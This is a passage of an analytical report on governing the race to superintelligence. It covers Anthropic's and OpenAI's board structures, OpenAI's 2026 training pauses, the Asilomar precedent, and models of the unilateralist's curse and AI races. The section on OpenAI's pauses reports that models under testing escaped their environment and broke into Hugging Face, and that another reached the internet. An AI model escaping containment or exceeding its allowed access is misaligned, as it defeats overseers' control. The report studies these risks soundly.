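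Amodei writes that a leading company has more influence over the others, but he concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, makes this his main objection. He argues that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence in order to lead a race to the top on safety, and that this encourages its rivals to join both races. He thinks the gain in safety doesn't justify the acceleration, because he considers even Anthropic's safety standard woefully inadequate. He also cites Amodei's own footnote, which says that a company can set an example from second place.

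Amodei and Mowshowitz disagree about how much a careful developer speeds up superintelligence and how much its example reduces the risk. Suppose that each additional year of preparation reduces the risk by a fifth. A careful developer that brings superintelligence forward by one year then multiplies the risk by 1 ÷ 0.8, or 1.25. To make the world safer overall, its example has to reduce the risk by more than 20%, or by more than 36% if it brings the date forward by two years. Amodei would say that the acceleration is smaller than this, because others would have arrived at nearly the same time, and that stronger models also help with defence. Mowshowitz would say that the example reduces the risk by less than is needed, because the practices that spread are not the ones that would matter for superintelligence. Nobody has measured the acceleration or the reduction in risk.

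There is some evidence that precautions get copied. Anthropic committed to admitting embedded evaluators before anyone required it to, and the White House has since urged the whole industry to take similar steps. But other companies also set good examples, and Anthropic doesn't always follow them. Axios reported that in February 2026 Anthropic softened an earlier commitment to pause development if its models reached certain capabilities. When OpenAI paused some of its training in August, Anthropic responded that its own guardrails prevent the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). That may have been true, but it meant that pausing, the more expensive precaution, did not spread.

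Competition also limits how far a company will go in setting an example. Mowshowitz concludes from the October filing that Anthropic will admit evaluators on its own but will slow its frontier work only if the rest of the industry does too. Amodei, who wants much of this written into law, considers a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable. He believes AI can be built safely but says that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". His company has not said what evidence would change its mind, and by the time it did, it would have the commitments described above.

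### Whether careful people should stay

If the Race to the Top works because of the recruits it attracts, their departure could weaken it. On 8 October 2026 Yoshua Bengio published an appeal titled *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*.

Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026). By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit. He called the company's culture "broken", according to *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (Digital Market Reports, 2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when it needs to.

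People who leave AI companies and people who stay don't necessarily disagree about the danger. After Coxon's resignation, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, said he personally put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at more than 10%, though he judged current models to be low-risk. He and Coxon seem to differ more over what a worried person can achieve inside an AI company.

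The usual argument for staying at an AI company is that somebody less worried would take the job. A company that lost its most cautious employees would still train its next model, with fewer people to notice when something went wrong or to tell outside evaluators about it. But a respected safety team also makes it easier for a company to hire, reassure regulators and sell its products. If the team can't change any important decision, its members are mainly helping the company do those things.

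How much reason someone has to stay at an AI company depends on what they can stop. OpenAI's head of safety has a strong reason to stay because they can veto a frontier training run, at least under the company's draft guidelines. A junior researcher whose warnings go unanswered has less reason. Speaking up can also hurt an employee, as safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed have argued, and anyone afraid of losing a job or a large holding of shares is a weaker check than their formal role suggests.

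### Who can say no at Anthropic

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance the interests of shareholders and of people affected by the company's conduct with its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. This lets directors sacrifice profit for safety but doesn't require them to, so it matters a great deal who chooses them.

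Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, describes how the company's board is elected. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company, elects and removes a majority of the board, currently four of the seven directors. Shareholders elect the other three, but a single share, held by a company the seven founders own, carries 50.1% of that vote. The founders can therefore decide the outcome even if everyone who bought shares in November votes against them.

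This protects Anthropic from shareholders who might want it to go faster, but not from the founders' own mistakes, which the trust is meant to guard against. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) describes the trust as opaque and able to stop company decisions. But *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that in its filing Anthropic expressly denied the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy. Both accounts can be true if the trust acts through the directors it appoints.

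This would be a slow way to stop a training run, because the trustees would have to learn of the problem, fail to persuade their directors, replace them, and wait for the new ones to instruct the management. It is better suited to removing a reckless chief executive than to preventing a single dangerous decision. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement for management to defer to the board about whether to release a dangerous model.

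The trust can also lose its majority by accident. In early October one of its four board seats was vacant, which left three directors on each side, and the chief executive could break a tie. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, loops (2026) worked this out from the company's charter and urged the trust to fill the seat. The same post notes that the company had to give the trust advance notice of certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else, presumably so that the trust's directors could object. The trust's governing agreement was not public.

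The trustees choose their own successors, who serve renewable one-year terms. At the time of the filing, the four trustees were the head of a health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz thinks they look like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Frazier called the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals", so even an elaborate legal structure depends on whether a few people are thoughtful.

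Others can change the structure. Before the listing, a supermajority of Anthropic's investors had a power of termination, which Fortune (2026) in June called a kill switch. Mowshowitz reads the new rules as letting the founders overrule the trust if the employees agree. Employees receive a special class of share that votes on only a few matters, and this appears to be the most important of them. Their vote is a real check on the founders. But OpenAI's employees sided with their chief executive in 2023, and Anthropic's might do the same in a crisis, especially if the trust's decision threatened the value of their shares.

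The founders' power ends if the number of founders in their joint company stays below three for 90 days. If most of them can't agree on how to vote their share, their votes are split in the same proportions as the public shareholders' votes, which would give those shareholders influence they don't normally have under this structure.

### Who can say no at OpenAI

OpenAI's commercial arm has also been a public benefit corporation since October 2025. The non-profit OpenAI Foundation owns 26% of it but can appoint and remove all its directors, a broader power than Anthropic's trust has. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require changes to safety procedures and halt a model's release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. OpenAI accepted these terms in an agreement with California's attorney general.

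Normally, an internal group assesses each model and recommends safeguards, and Altman or someone he designates decides whether those safeguards are good enough. That decision stands unless the committee steps in. The committee's explicit veto power also covers only releases, not training or internal use.

Many directors of OpenAI's foundation also sit on the board of the business they oversee. Ellen Aprill, an expert on non-profit law at UCLA, said of their position that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". OpenAI has made some exceptions. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, serves only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano, who joined that board in September 2026, attends the commercial board's meetings without a vote.

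OpenAI's structure has one advantage over Anthropic's: elected officials outside the company are party to it. If OpenAI wanted weaker terms, it would have to go back to the attorneys general of California and Delaware. A critic quoted by Fortune in June would not be surprised if OpenAI did that if the structure made it hard to sell shares at a good price. The attorneys general could refuse, but they would be under pressure from a very large local employer.

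### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI has actually stopped some of its work, and it did so twice within two months.

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in Astra, an unreleased model. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) explained that OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, required the company to slow development at that point until it had the right safeguards.

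On 18 August OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. Fortune (2026) reported that it was the first time the company had paused any development over safety. Work could resume once it met new requirements for isolation and monitoring. Many of the jobs involving Astra had not met them when the pause ended, and the largest planned training run remained on hold while researchers gathered evidence from smaller runs.

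The improvements did not prevent the incident of 20 September, in which a model reached the internet through a configuration error. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models again. Kahn (2026) reported the decision within a week in *OpenAI pauses training a second time*. This pause lasted until 1 October. On 23 October OpenAI announced that it had resumed training and internal use under tighter security, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*.

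The August pause is fairly good evidence that a written commitment can affect a company's behaviour. OpenAI had named a threshold in advance, announced within a day of its decision that it might have reached that threshold, and accepted a delay when investors were already unhappy with its growth. A company that ignored its own rules whenever they hurt its business would have found a reason to rate Astra lower.

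The pauses are weaker evidence that a company would stop for long. Each lasted about two weeks or less, and both followed an actual escape. OpenAI decided for itself when the new safeguards were adequate. Altman said the August pause would affect later releases, but he still expected to launch new models soon. Some sceptics quoted by 刘 suspected marketing or a convenient excuse for a training run that was going badly, and pointed out that outsiders could not tell the difference. An embedded evaluator could have settled the question.

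OpenAI has also reportedly broken up its Preparedness team, which shares its name with the framework. Moving safety specialists into the teams that train models can bring them closer to the decisions, but it also makes them answer to managers whose success depends on finishing the model. The commitment that worked in August needed somebody to report that Astra might have crossed the line, which is easier to do from a team with its own leader.

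### How biologists restrained themselves

Scientists have once before voluntarily paused promising research because they feared its results. In the early 1970s Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a virus that causes tumours in rodents into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues objected, and he postponed the experiment. In July 1974 he and ten others published a letter about recombinant DNA, which is DNA joined from different organisms. The letter asked scientists everywhere to defer experiments that would give bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, and experiments that would insert DNA from animal viruses. The signatories included Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had done much to invent the technique.

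As far as anyone knows, everyone complied with the moratorium. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide what should replace it. They agreed to match the precautions to the estimated hazard of each experiment. Riskier experiments would need better-sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them, and the most dangerous would remain off limits. Agreement was hard to reach, and lawyers probably helped by spending part of the last evening explaining who might be liable for an accident.

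The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of this research, turned the recommendations into detailed guidelines in June 1976. A university that broke them risked losing its grants. From 1979 the NIH relaxed the rules, and by the early 1980s most experiments were exempt. Researchers had tested some of the original fears. In one study they put DNA from a mouse virus into bacteria, under the strictest containment, and found it far less infectious to mice than the virus.

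Restraint became harder once money was involved, and competitors quickly found gaps in the rules. In 1977 a team at the University of California, San Francisco, racing to clone the rat insulin gene, used a DNA carrier that the NIH had not yet certified. A Harvard group that wanted to work with the human insulin gene had to take its experiments to a military laboratory in England. Genentech, which Boyer had co-founded in 1976, built the gene from chemicals. The guidelines were written for natural DNA, so Genentech avoided the restrictions without breaking a rule, and it won the race in 1978.

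The 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA experiments succeeded partly because few laboratories could do them. Frontier AI is still similar, because few developers have the money and hardware to train the strongest models. The other conditions that helped the moratorium succeed are gone. Public agencies funded most recombinant DNA research and could enforce the rules by withholding grants, whereas private investors and customers pay for frontier AI. No company's survival depended on the work in 1974, and a biologist who waited seven months lost some time and perhaps a little credit. Berg wrote in *Nature* in 2008 that scientists at public institutions should agree on rules with the public as early as possible, because it would be too late once corporate scientists dominated a field.

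The biologists also had an authority over their work that most AI researchers lack. Those who signed the 1974 letter ran laboratories and could keep their promise by not doing certain experiments. Employees of the frontier developers have signed a joint statement about pacing their work, but their employers can go ahead with a training run without any one of them.

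## What happens when many groups can build it

The word "only" covers every developer, so one developer meeting all four conditions is not enough if a careless rival could go ahead. The number of groups that could build a superintelligence therefore matters, as does how they react to one another.

### The unilateralist's curse

The more groups that can build superintelligence, the greater the risk that one of them will build it by misjudgment, even if they all have good intentions. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes several agents who can each take a step that affects everyone. All of them want what is best for everyone, but each has to estimate whether the step is a good idea, and the estimates contain errors. If the step is harmful, one agent who badly overestimates its value is enough to cause the harm.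 One of the paper's examples is Thomas Austin, a grazier who released a dozen or two rabbits in Australia in 1859, as many other people could have done.

In the simplest case, n groups each have a probability p of wrongly judging the act to be safe, and their errors are independent. One group holds back with probability 1 − p, so all of them hold back with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The probability that somebody proceeds is therefore

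1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.1, this is 10% for one group, 41% for five and 65% for ten.

Some groups are more careful than others. Suppose four groups each have a 2% chance of wrongly deciding to build superintelligence, and a fifth has a 30% chance. The chance that at least one of them does so is 35%. If the four careful groups never made this mistake, the chance would still be 30%, but if the careless group reduced its own chance to 10%, the total would fall to 17%. A careful developer may therefore do more good by helping its least careful rival than by improving its own procedures.

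Bostrom and his co-authors propose three kinds of remedy. The agents can share their data and reasoning before anyone acts, although people often still disagree after a full discussion, and some of the data may be dangerous to share. They can also discount their own optimism. An agent's decision to act makes a difference only if everyone else has decided against it, so the agent should consider what the others might have noticed. In the paper's worked example, two agents should each act only if their estimate of the action's value is at least 0.54 standard deviations above zero, and with four agents the threshold rises to one standard deviation. Finally, the agents can keep their own opinions but leave the decision to a law, an institution or a majority vote, which the paper summarises as "comply in action, defy in thought". Even a rule that the tallest agent decides would remove the bias,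 although it has few other merits.

*Rational Unilateralists Aren’t So Cursed* points out that the basic result applies to agents who skip the second remedy. Suppose five groups each judge correctly 75% of the time and start with even odds that the act is good. If one group gets a favourable result and the other four hold back because theirs were unfavourable, the odds are 27 to 1 that the act is bad, and that group, if rational, would hold back too. But if everyone reasons like this, holding back no longer reveals what anyone found, so the inference fails. The post concludes that rational agents do better than naive ones but still make many mistakes, and that a majority vote would do far better.

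This offers little reassurance about AI. A frontier developer sees its rivals training models, so it has no widespread restraint to learn from. A vote among developers would also be skewed, because people who thought the project too dangerous may never have acquired the means to carry it out. Bostrom and colleagues recognise this problem for such votes in general.

The errors are unlikely to be independent either, because frontier developers use similar methods, read the same research and hire one another's staff. The table compares fully independent errors with perfectly correlated ones for five groups that are each wrong 10% of the time.

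| Errors | Somebody proceeds if each group decides alone | The groups proceed if a majority decides |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 41% | 0.9% |
| Identical | 10% | 10% |

If all five groups make the same mistakes, they are no more dangerous than one group, but they also can't correct each other. Shared optimism is worse, because it raises p for every group. *The Unilateralist's Curse*, an earlier working paper by Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013), notes that even a single agent is likely to go ahead if it is optimistic enough. People who start AI companies are probably more optimistic about AI than most people.

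*The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* objects that unilateral action has usually been beneficial. Bostrom and his co-authors discuss the example of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War when most colleagues with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't, and suggest that mavericks may have done good by offsetting too much conformity elsewhere. The objection is weaker for superintelligence. A society can tolerate many failed experiments if it survives each of them and can reverse the damage, but it might not survive an uncontrolled superintelligence or be able to reverse the damage it caused.

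### One scientist and a near-universal norm

In genetics, one person recently broke a rule that nearly everyone else kept. In December 2015 the organisers of an international summit in Washington declared that it would be irresponsible to create babies from edited embryos until scientists had resolved the safety questions and there was broad consensus in society. Many countries already banned the practice, and China's official guidelines did not allow it. The 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* sets nearly the same two conditions for superintelligence as the summit did for edited embryos.

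In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced that twin girls had been born from embryos he had edited. He had tried to make them resistant to HIV by disabling a gene called CCR5. The edits did not match the natural mutation known to give resistance, and doctors already had safer ways to prevent infection from the father, who had HIV. He told a conference in Hong Kong that he was proud of the work. Several foreign scientists had known about his plans, and some had advised against them, but nobody stopped him. Investigators later found that his team had forged ethical review documents.

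A Chinese court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison in December 2019 and fined him three million yuan. By then a third edited child had been born. In 2021 China made implanting edited embryos a crime, and the World Health Organization published recommendations on governing the technology. No one is publicly known to have repeated the experiment since, though by 2025 American start-ups were raising money to research embryo editing.

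The norm failed to prevent the first case but seems to have helped prevent a second. With so many laboratories able to edit an embryo, the first case is not very surprising. If 300 had the skill and each had a 1% chance of trying, there was a 95% chance that at least one would try. Frontier AI is easier to police because a developer needs a large data centre, whereas He Jiankui needed only a small team and a cooperative clinic. But his punishment came after the births. Punishing the first violator can deter imitators when the violation affects three children, but it would be of little use if the violation were a superintelligence that nobody could control.

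### A race in which safety costs speed

The unilateralist's curse arises even among people who care only about the common good. Developers also want to win, and *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models what happens when they can get ahead by taking fewer precautions.

In their model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest value of capability minus safety wins. Its AI then succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity and ranges from 0, when the team doesn't care who wins, to 1, when it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

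Suppose first that nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε increases its chance of winning by about ε/μ, and winning instead of losing to a rival is worth s × e. However, the team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case it has added ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when

s = μ/(en)

or at complete safety, if this comes to more than 1. Adding teams lowers s because each team is less likely to win without gambling, and so has less to lose by it. Enmity also lowers s. A higher μ raises it, because cutting corners doesn't help much when ability decides the race.

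The risk of disaster also depends on what the teams know. These figures follow from the paper's formulas with μ = 2 and e = 1:

| What each team knows | Risk with two teams | Risk with five teams |
|---|---|---|
| No team's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability only | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

Knowledge of teams' capabilities is dangerous because it shows teams when taking risks with safety would help them win. A team that knows it is weak takes more risks. If everyone's capability is public, a leader with a close rival cuts safety to stay ahead, while a leader with a long lead can be careful. But adding teams can reduce the risk when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal to winning, because only weak teams take risks with safety and a weak team is unlikely to beat many others.

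The model only partly fits today's industry. Safety does slow development, as OpenAI's 20% overhead for monitoring illustrates, but some safety work also makes AI systems more useful. The lead has changed hands repeatedly and the losers have stayed in business, so developers have less reason to gamble than they would in a race with a single prize. That could change if recursive self-improvement made the first lead permanent. The model also understates the risk by assuming that only the winner can cause a disaster, when a developer in fourth place can lose control of an AI system too.

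The biggest difference may be that the teams choose once and can't respond to each other. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can instead change speed at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. If the leader gets too far ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster. When the danger is low, the firms race. When it is high, racing at full speed is no longer stable but a slower pace is. At intermediate levels, either can be stable. Keeping to a slower pace is harder if firms can hide their internal capabilities until deployment, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

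The two models concern different uses of information, so this need not contradict the 2013 result. A team that knows how strong a rival is may be tempted to gamble, but a team that can see what the rival does can match its restraint. Developers who want to pace themselves therefore need to know whether the others are keeping to the agreed speed more than they need a detailed ranking of everyone's models. Checking this is difficult when the strongest models are unreleased.

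*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a race between labs whose AI is already taking over AI research. Each lab bears only part of the risk that its speed creates but keeps the whole benefit of arriving earlier. In the model, three racing labs get from fully automated programming to AI that surpasses the best human experts in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. That chance is 53% with two racing labs and 81% with four. If the three labs followed a common rule that maximised their joint payoff, they would take 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would be 6%.

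The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, and Gan fitted the intensity of the race to match an assumed level of research, so the results are not forecasts. A common rule would help less if the danger at full speed is lower than assumed. The more useful result is that a limit achieves much less when one lab adopts it alone than when it applies to every lab, because the other labs slow down only part of the way.

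### How many groups are near the frontier

The number of groups, n, depends on how far behind the frontier a group can be and still count. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have the strongest public models. Meta and xAI also train large models, and Gan lists all five companies among the signatories of a White House accord in September 2026. Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, make the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. These models are some months behind the leading American ones. So n is three if only groups at the frontier count, and perhaps ten if groups within about a year of it count too.

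*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, by Matthew Rendall, Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Leonard Dung, cites a 2020 survey that found 72 projects in 37 countries working towards artificial general intelligence, several run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Most of these projects never had the hardware to get near the frontier, so the survey is better evidence of how many people would like to build such a system than of how many can.

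More of the groups that want to build a superintelligence will probably become able to. If better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given ability by a factor of three each year, a training run that costs $1 billion now would cost about $37 million in three years and $4 million in five, even if chips didn't get any cheaper. Thousands of organisations could afford $4 million. The claim this report examines applies to every group that builds a superintelligence, including those that do so after the leaders. A prohibition therefore has to cover more groups the longer it lasts, unless it also slows research on algorithms or limits access to chips.

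Open weights add still more groups to the field, because a group that downloads a strong model can skip pretraining and go straight to reinforcement learning. The developer can't recall those copies if someone later discovers a danger. Gan, by contrast, argues that if every lab published its findings on capabilities immediately, none could get ahead and they would have no reason to race. But Gan acknowledges that real releases come late, that labs keep some research private, and that published findings also reach foreign rivals. Gan's calculation also assumes a fixed number of labs, while open publication would tend to increase it.

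### Why employees say no company can slow down alone

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement about the automation of AI research. It warns that capabilities could accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the systems, and asks the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for pacing that research. According to the statement, governments are needed because every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down unilaterally.

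The signatories included Dario Amodei and Jared Kaplan of Anthropic, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. When the statement came out, Stan (2026) reported in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* that Anthropic and OpenAI had officially endorsed it. Stan also pointed out that it asked for the means to slow down later and did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

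Some employees were blunter in comments beside their signatures. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that the world was in "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion" and had to coordinate to slow it down. John Schulman of Thinking Machines, another AI company, valued the statement because it established common knowledge that coordination might become necessary. He also wanted companies to start designing the coordination mechanisms before the government got involved.

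Schulman's point about common knowledge is important because companies that each privately want to slow down will all keep going if they think the others don't. A public statement by senior people at several companies makes that mistake less likely. But the statement is easy to sign, and critics of pacing have warned that government intervention could protect the leading companies from competition. Some signatories are also executives who could slow their own companies without waiting for a government, as OpenAI did briefly in August and September.

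### "Others will build it, so we must"

People often justify building superintelligence by arguing that others will build it anyway, so a careful group should get there first. Sam Altman and his colleagues came close to this argument in 2023 when they wrote that stopping superintelligence would be difficult and risky. Amodei's Race to the Top is a more modest version, in which a careful company tries to improve its rivals as well as stay ahead of them.

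The argument for joining the race can be right. Suppose a rival working alone would have a 30% chance of causing a disaster, and a more careful group would have a 10% chance. If the careful group joins and has an even chance of finishing first, the overall risk falls from 30% to 20%.

But this assumes that the rival is certain to go ahead and that competition changes nobody's behaviour. If the race makes both groups hurry and adds 15 percentage points to the risk from each, the total rises from 20% to 35%, which is higher than the 30% risk if the careful group had stayed out. Joining reduces the total risk only if hurrying adds less than 10 percentage points. If the rival had only a 50% chance of going ahead without competition, the risk from staying out would have been 15%, so joining would increase the risk even if nobody hurried.

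A careful group might reply that a long lead gives it time to work on safety. The 2013 race model supports this, since a leader far in front can take precautions and still win. But its lead may make the groups behind it more reckless. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that players who fell behind tended to turn to unsafe development. This evidence is only suggestive, because the game was short and simple and the analysis was exploratory.

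Joseph Rotblat's experience with the atomic bomb shows how reasonable the argument can look. In 1939 Rotblat, a Polish physicist, realised that uranium might sustain an explosive chain reaction, and at first he resolved to tell nobody. He changed his mind when war broke out because he thought Germany was probably working on a bomb. According to Bostrom and his co-authors, he triggered Britain's bomb project by confiding in colleagues. He later joined the Manhattan Project, but left in 1944 after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat. His fear was sensible given what he knew in 1939, but by the time he left, the project no longer depended on it. Work continued, and the United States tested its first bomb two months after Germany surrendered.

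Rendall and his co-authors argue that the United States could make a similar mistake about China. They see three dangers in a race to superintelligence: the United States might lose, the race might lead to war, and humanity might lose control of the winning system. War could start if one side attacked first because it feared the other was about to gain a decisive advantage, or if both sides handed more military decisions to AI. They think China has not behaved like a country racing to superintelligence, at least in public, and they don't see the secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race. But if American leaders keep insisting there is a race, China may decide it has to join.

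The evidence on China is mixed. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, named superintelligence as a goal in September 2025, and a secret state programme would not show up in public behaviour. But a company's ambition is different from a government's decision to race at any cost. Rendall and his co-authors also observe that much of the lobbying about a Chinese threat comes from the technology industry, which has a stake in whether the threat is believed.

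Whether a rival would stop depends partly on how dangerous it thinks the race is. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms deciding when to stop developing a risky technology. If the risk is low compared with the profits, each firm continues whatever the other does. If the risk is high, each prefers to stop provided that the other stops too. Amodei and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, appeared to hold this second preference in January 2026, when both said they would favour a pause if everyone else paused. In the model, firms fail to stop together if they are slow to notice that a rival has stopped, or if they suspect that it never will. With too little trust, they race until disaster, although both would rather stop together.

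Two papers about races between countries reach apparently opposite conclusions. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that the risk of a shared catastrophe doesn't deter a country from racing, because holding back doesn't avoid the danger if the other side will create it anyway. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium. Its model gives a safe victory a value of 1 and a safe defeat a value of 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage, and sets the safety of a country that races at 0.85.

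A simplified version shows how both can be right. In it, 0.85 represents a 15% chance of a disaster worth nothing, and two equal countries have paused. Each has an even chance of eventually winning safely, so keeping the pause is worth 1 − W/2 to each. Breaking it is worth at most 0.85, even if that guarantees victory, so both countries should keep the pause if W is below 0.3. But if one country is racing regardless, the other already faces the 15% risk and gains less by waiting. Whether "others will build it" is a good reason to build it too therefore depends on whether the others really would continue, and on how bad it would be to come second.

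Some of the evidence needed to settle this is obtainable. Purchases of advanced chips and the construction of data centres show roughly how soon a rival could build a superintelligence. The rival's safety staff, published tests and response to accidents give some idea of how careful it would be. The hardest thing to find out is what the rival would do if others stopped. A developer could test this by announcing a pause that outsiders can check and saying that the pause will continue only if named rivals join by a certain date. OpenAI's August pause did not test this, because the company's return to work did not depend on what anyone else did.

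## Who has the right to give permission

Even if every rival stopped and the one remaining developer met all four conditions, it would still be deciding for billions of people who had no part in the decision. A qualified surgeon needs the patient's agreement before operating, because being able to do something well doesn't give anyone the right to do it to other people. Similarly, a group might know how to build a superintelligence safely and still have no right to build it.

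Permission to build superintelligence would have to cover both the risk of an accident and the effects of a machine that works. The writer Sam Harris worried about both in an early essay for Edge, in which he imagined ten young men deciding whether to flip a switch. He thought even a machine that behaved exactly as intended could make a few people unimaginably rich and leave the rest to starve. Even a rumour that a Silicon Valley company was about to finish one, he wrote, might make Russia or China panic. Harris wrote that the question of whether a single company should decide humanity's fate "nearly answers itself". He also asked whether everyone should get a vote on the machine's values, but he did not say who should decide whether to build it.

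### Four accounts of who may decide

The most demanding account requires the consent of everyone exposed to the risk. Medical researchers follow a similar rule, under which volunteers must understand the trial, agree freely and be able to leave. Nobody could leave a world that contained a superintelligence, which is a good reason to ask people first. But any one person could then stop the project, and even if 99.9999% of the world's 8.2 billion people agreed, 8,200 would still refuse. Children and future generations can't consent at all. Waiting also affects people who never agreed to wait, such as a patient who dies of a disease that a superintelligence might have cured.

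Societies usually get around this problem by voting, and elected governments already decide many questions of shared risk without being experts. Tony Rost, who runs an organisation that studies the governance of advanced AI, gives the example of central banks. He explains in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) that legislators can safely let a bank set interest rates because they can see whether it meets its inflation target, question its leaders and replace them.

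However, a government answers only to its own voters. Americans make up about 4% of the world's population, and everyone else has no vote on what an American company builds. A government might also want a superintelligence as a weapon. Americans also don't have much faith in their own politicians on AI. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) found that 39% of adults in late September 2026 trusted neither party to handle AI well. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reported that 28% of registered voters polled in December 2025 thought the industry itself should oversee AI, while 26% chose state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president.

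In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed the common good principle, which says that people should develop superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity and in the service of widely shared ethical ideals. A company could adopt a version of it by promising to share with everyone any annual profit above, say, a trillion dollars. The promise costs almost nothing if the company makes it early, when it is very unlikely ever to earn that much.

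The principle sets an aim for the builders but doesn't settle who judges whether they are pursuing it. Anyone can claim to serve humanity, as OpenAI and Anthropic both do. The philosopher Philip Pettit, whose work Rost uses, argues that people are unfree if somebody has uncontrolled power to interfere in their lives, even if that power is never used. This gives a reason to object even if the builders keep their word, since people who lived well only through a company's generosity would still depend on its staying generous.

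Some people would let expert builders act without permission when delay is dangerous. A doctor may treat an unconscious patient because waiting could be fatal and the patient would presumably agree. Builders who expect a reckless rival to finish first can argue similarly, as could anyone who shares I. J. Good's belief that human survival depends on building superintelligence early.

But the builders stand to gain from the emergency they would be judging. The Roman republic handled emergencies better, because the Senate could appoint a dictator only for six months and only to preserve the existing constitution. Rost recalls that Cincinnatus, appointed in 458 BC, dealt with a military crisis in sixteen days and resigned. A company that declared its own emergency would have no outside body to appoint it and no time limit, and it might be unable to undo what it had done. Rost also cites David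 Estlund's "expert/boss fallacy", the mistake of thinking that knowing more gives people a right to command.

James O'Sullivan criticised the idea of AI firms as guardians in a December 2025 essay for the magazine *Noema*. The companies that warn about superintelligence are also building it, and their warnings can make them look like the only people qualified to manage it. This is a reason to have somebody other than the builders decide when an emergency justifies skipping the usual permission, though it doesn't show that the warnings are false.

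### What the 2025 poll asked

The 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for "strong public buy-in", which is less than everyone's consent but more than a government's approval. It doesn't specify which public, how strong the support must be or how to measure it. Campaigners often quote the Future of Life Institute's finding, from a poll released at about the same time, that 64% of Americans want to wait and 5% support the status quo.

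The polling firm behind it describes the survey in Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025). The firm questioned 2,000 American adults online between 29 September and 5 October 2025, with a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points. It told them that superhuman AI means systems that "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks". The description gave examples, such as inventing new technologies and outmanoeuvring human organisations, and mentioned both "enormous benefits" and "extreme risks". The respondents' views on how such AI should be developed were as follows:

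| View of superhuman AI | Share of adults |
|---|---|
| Nobody should ever develop it | 30% |
| Develop it only after confirming that it can be controlled and made safe | 34% |
| Ambiguous | 16% |
| Develop it through normal business processes | about 11% |
| Develop it as quickly as possible | 5% |

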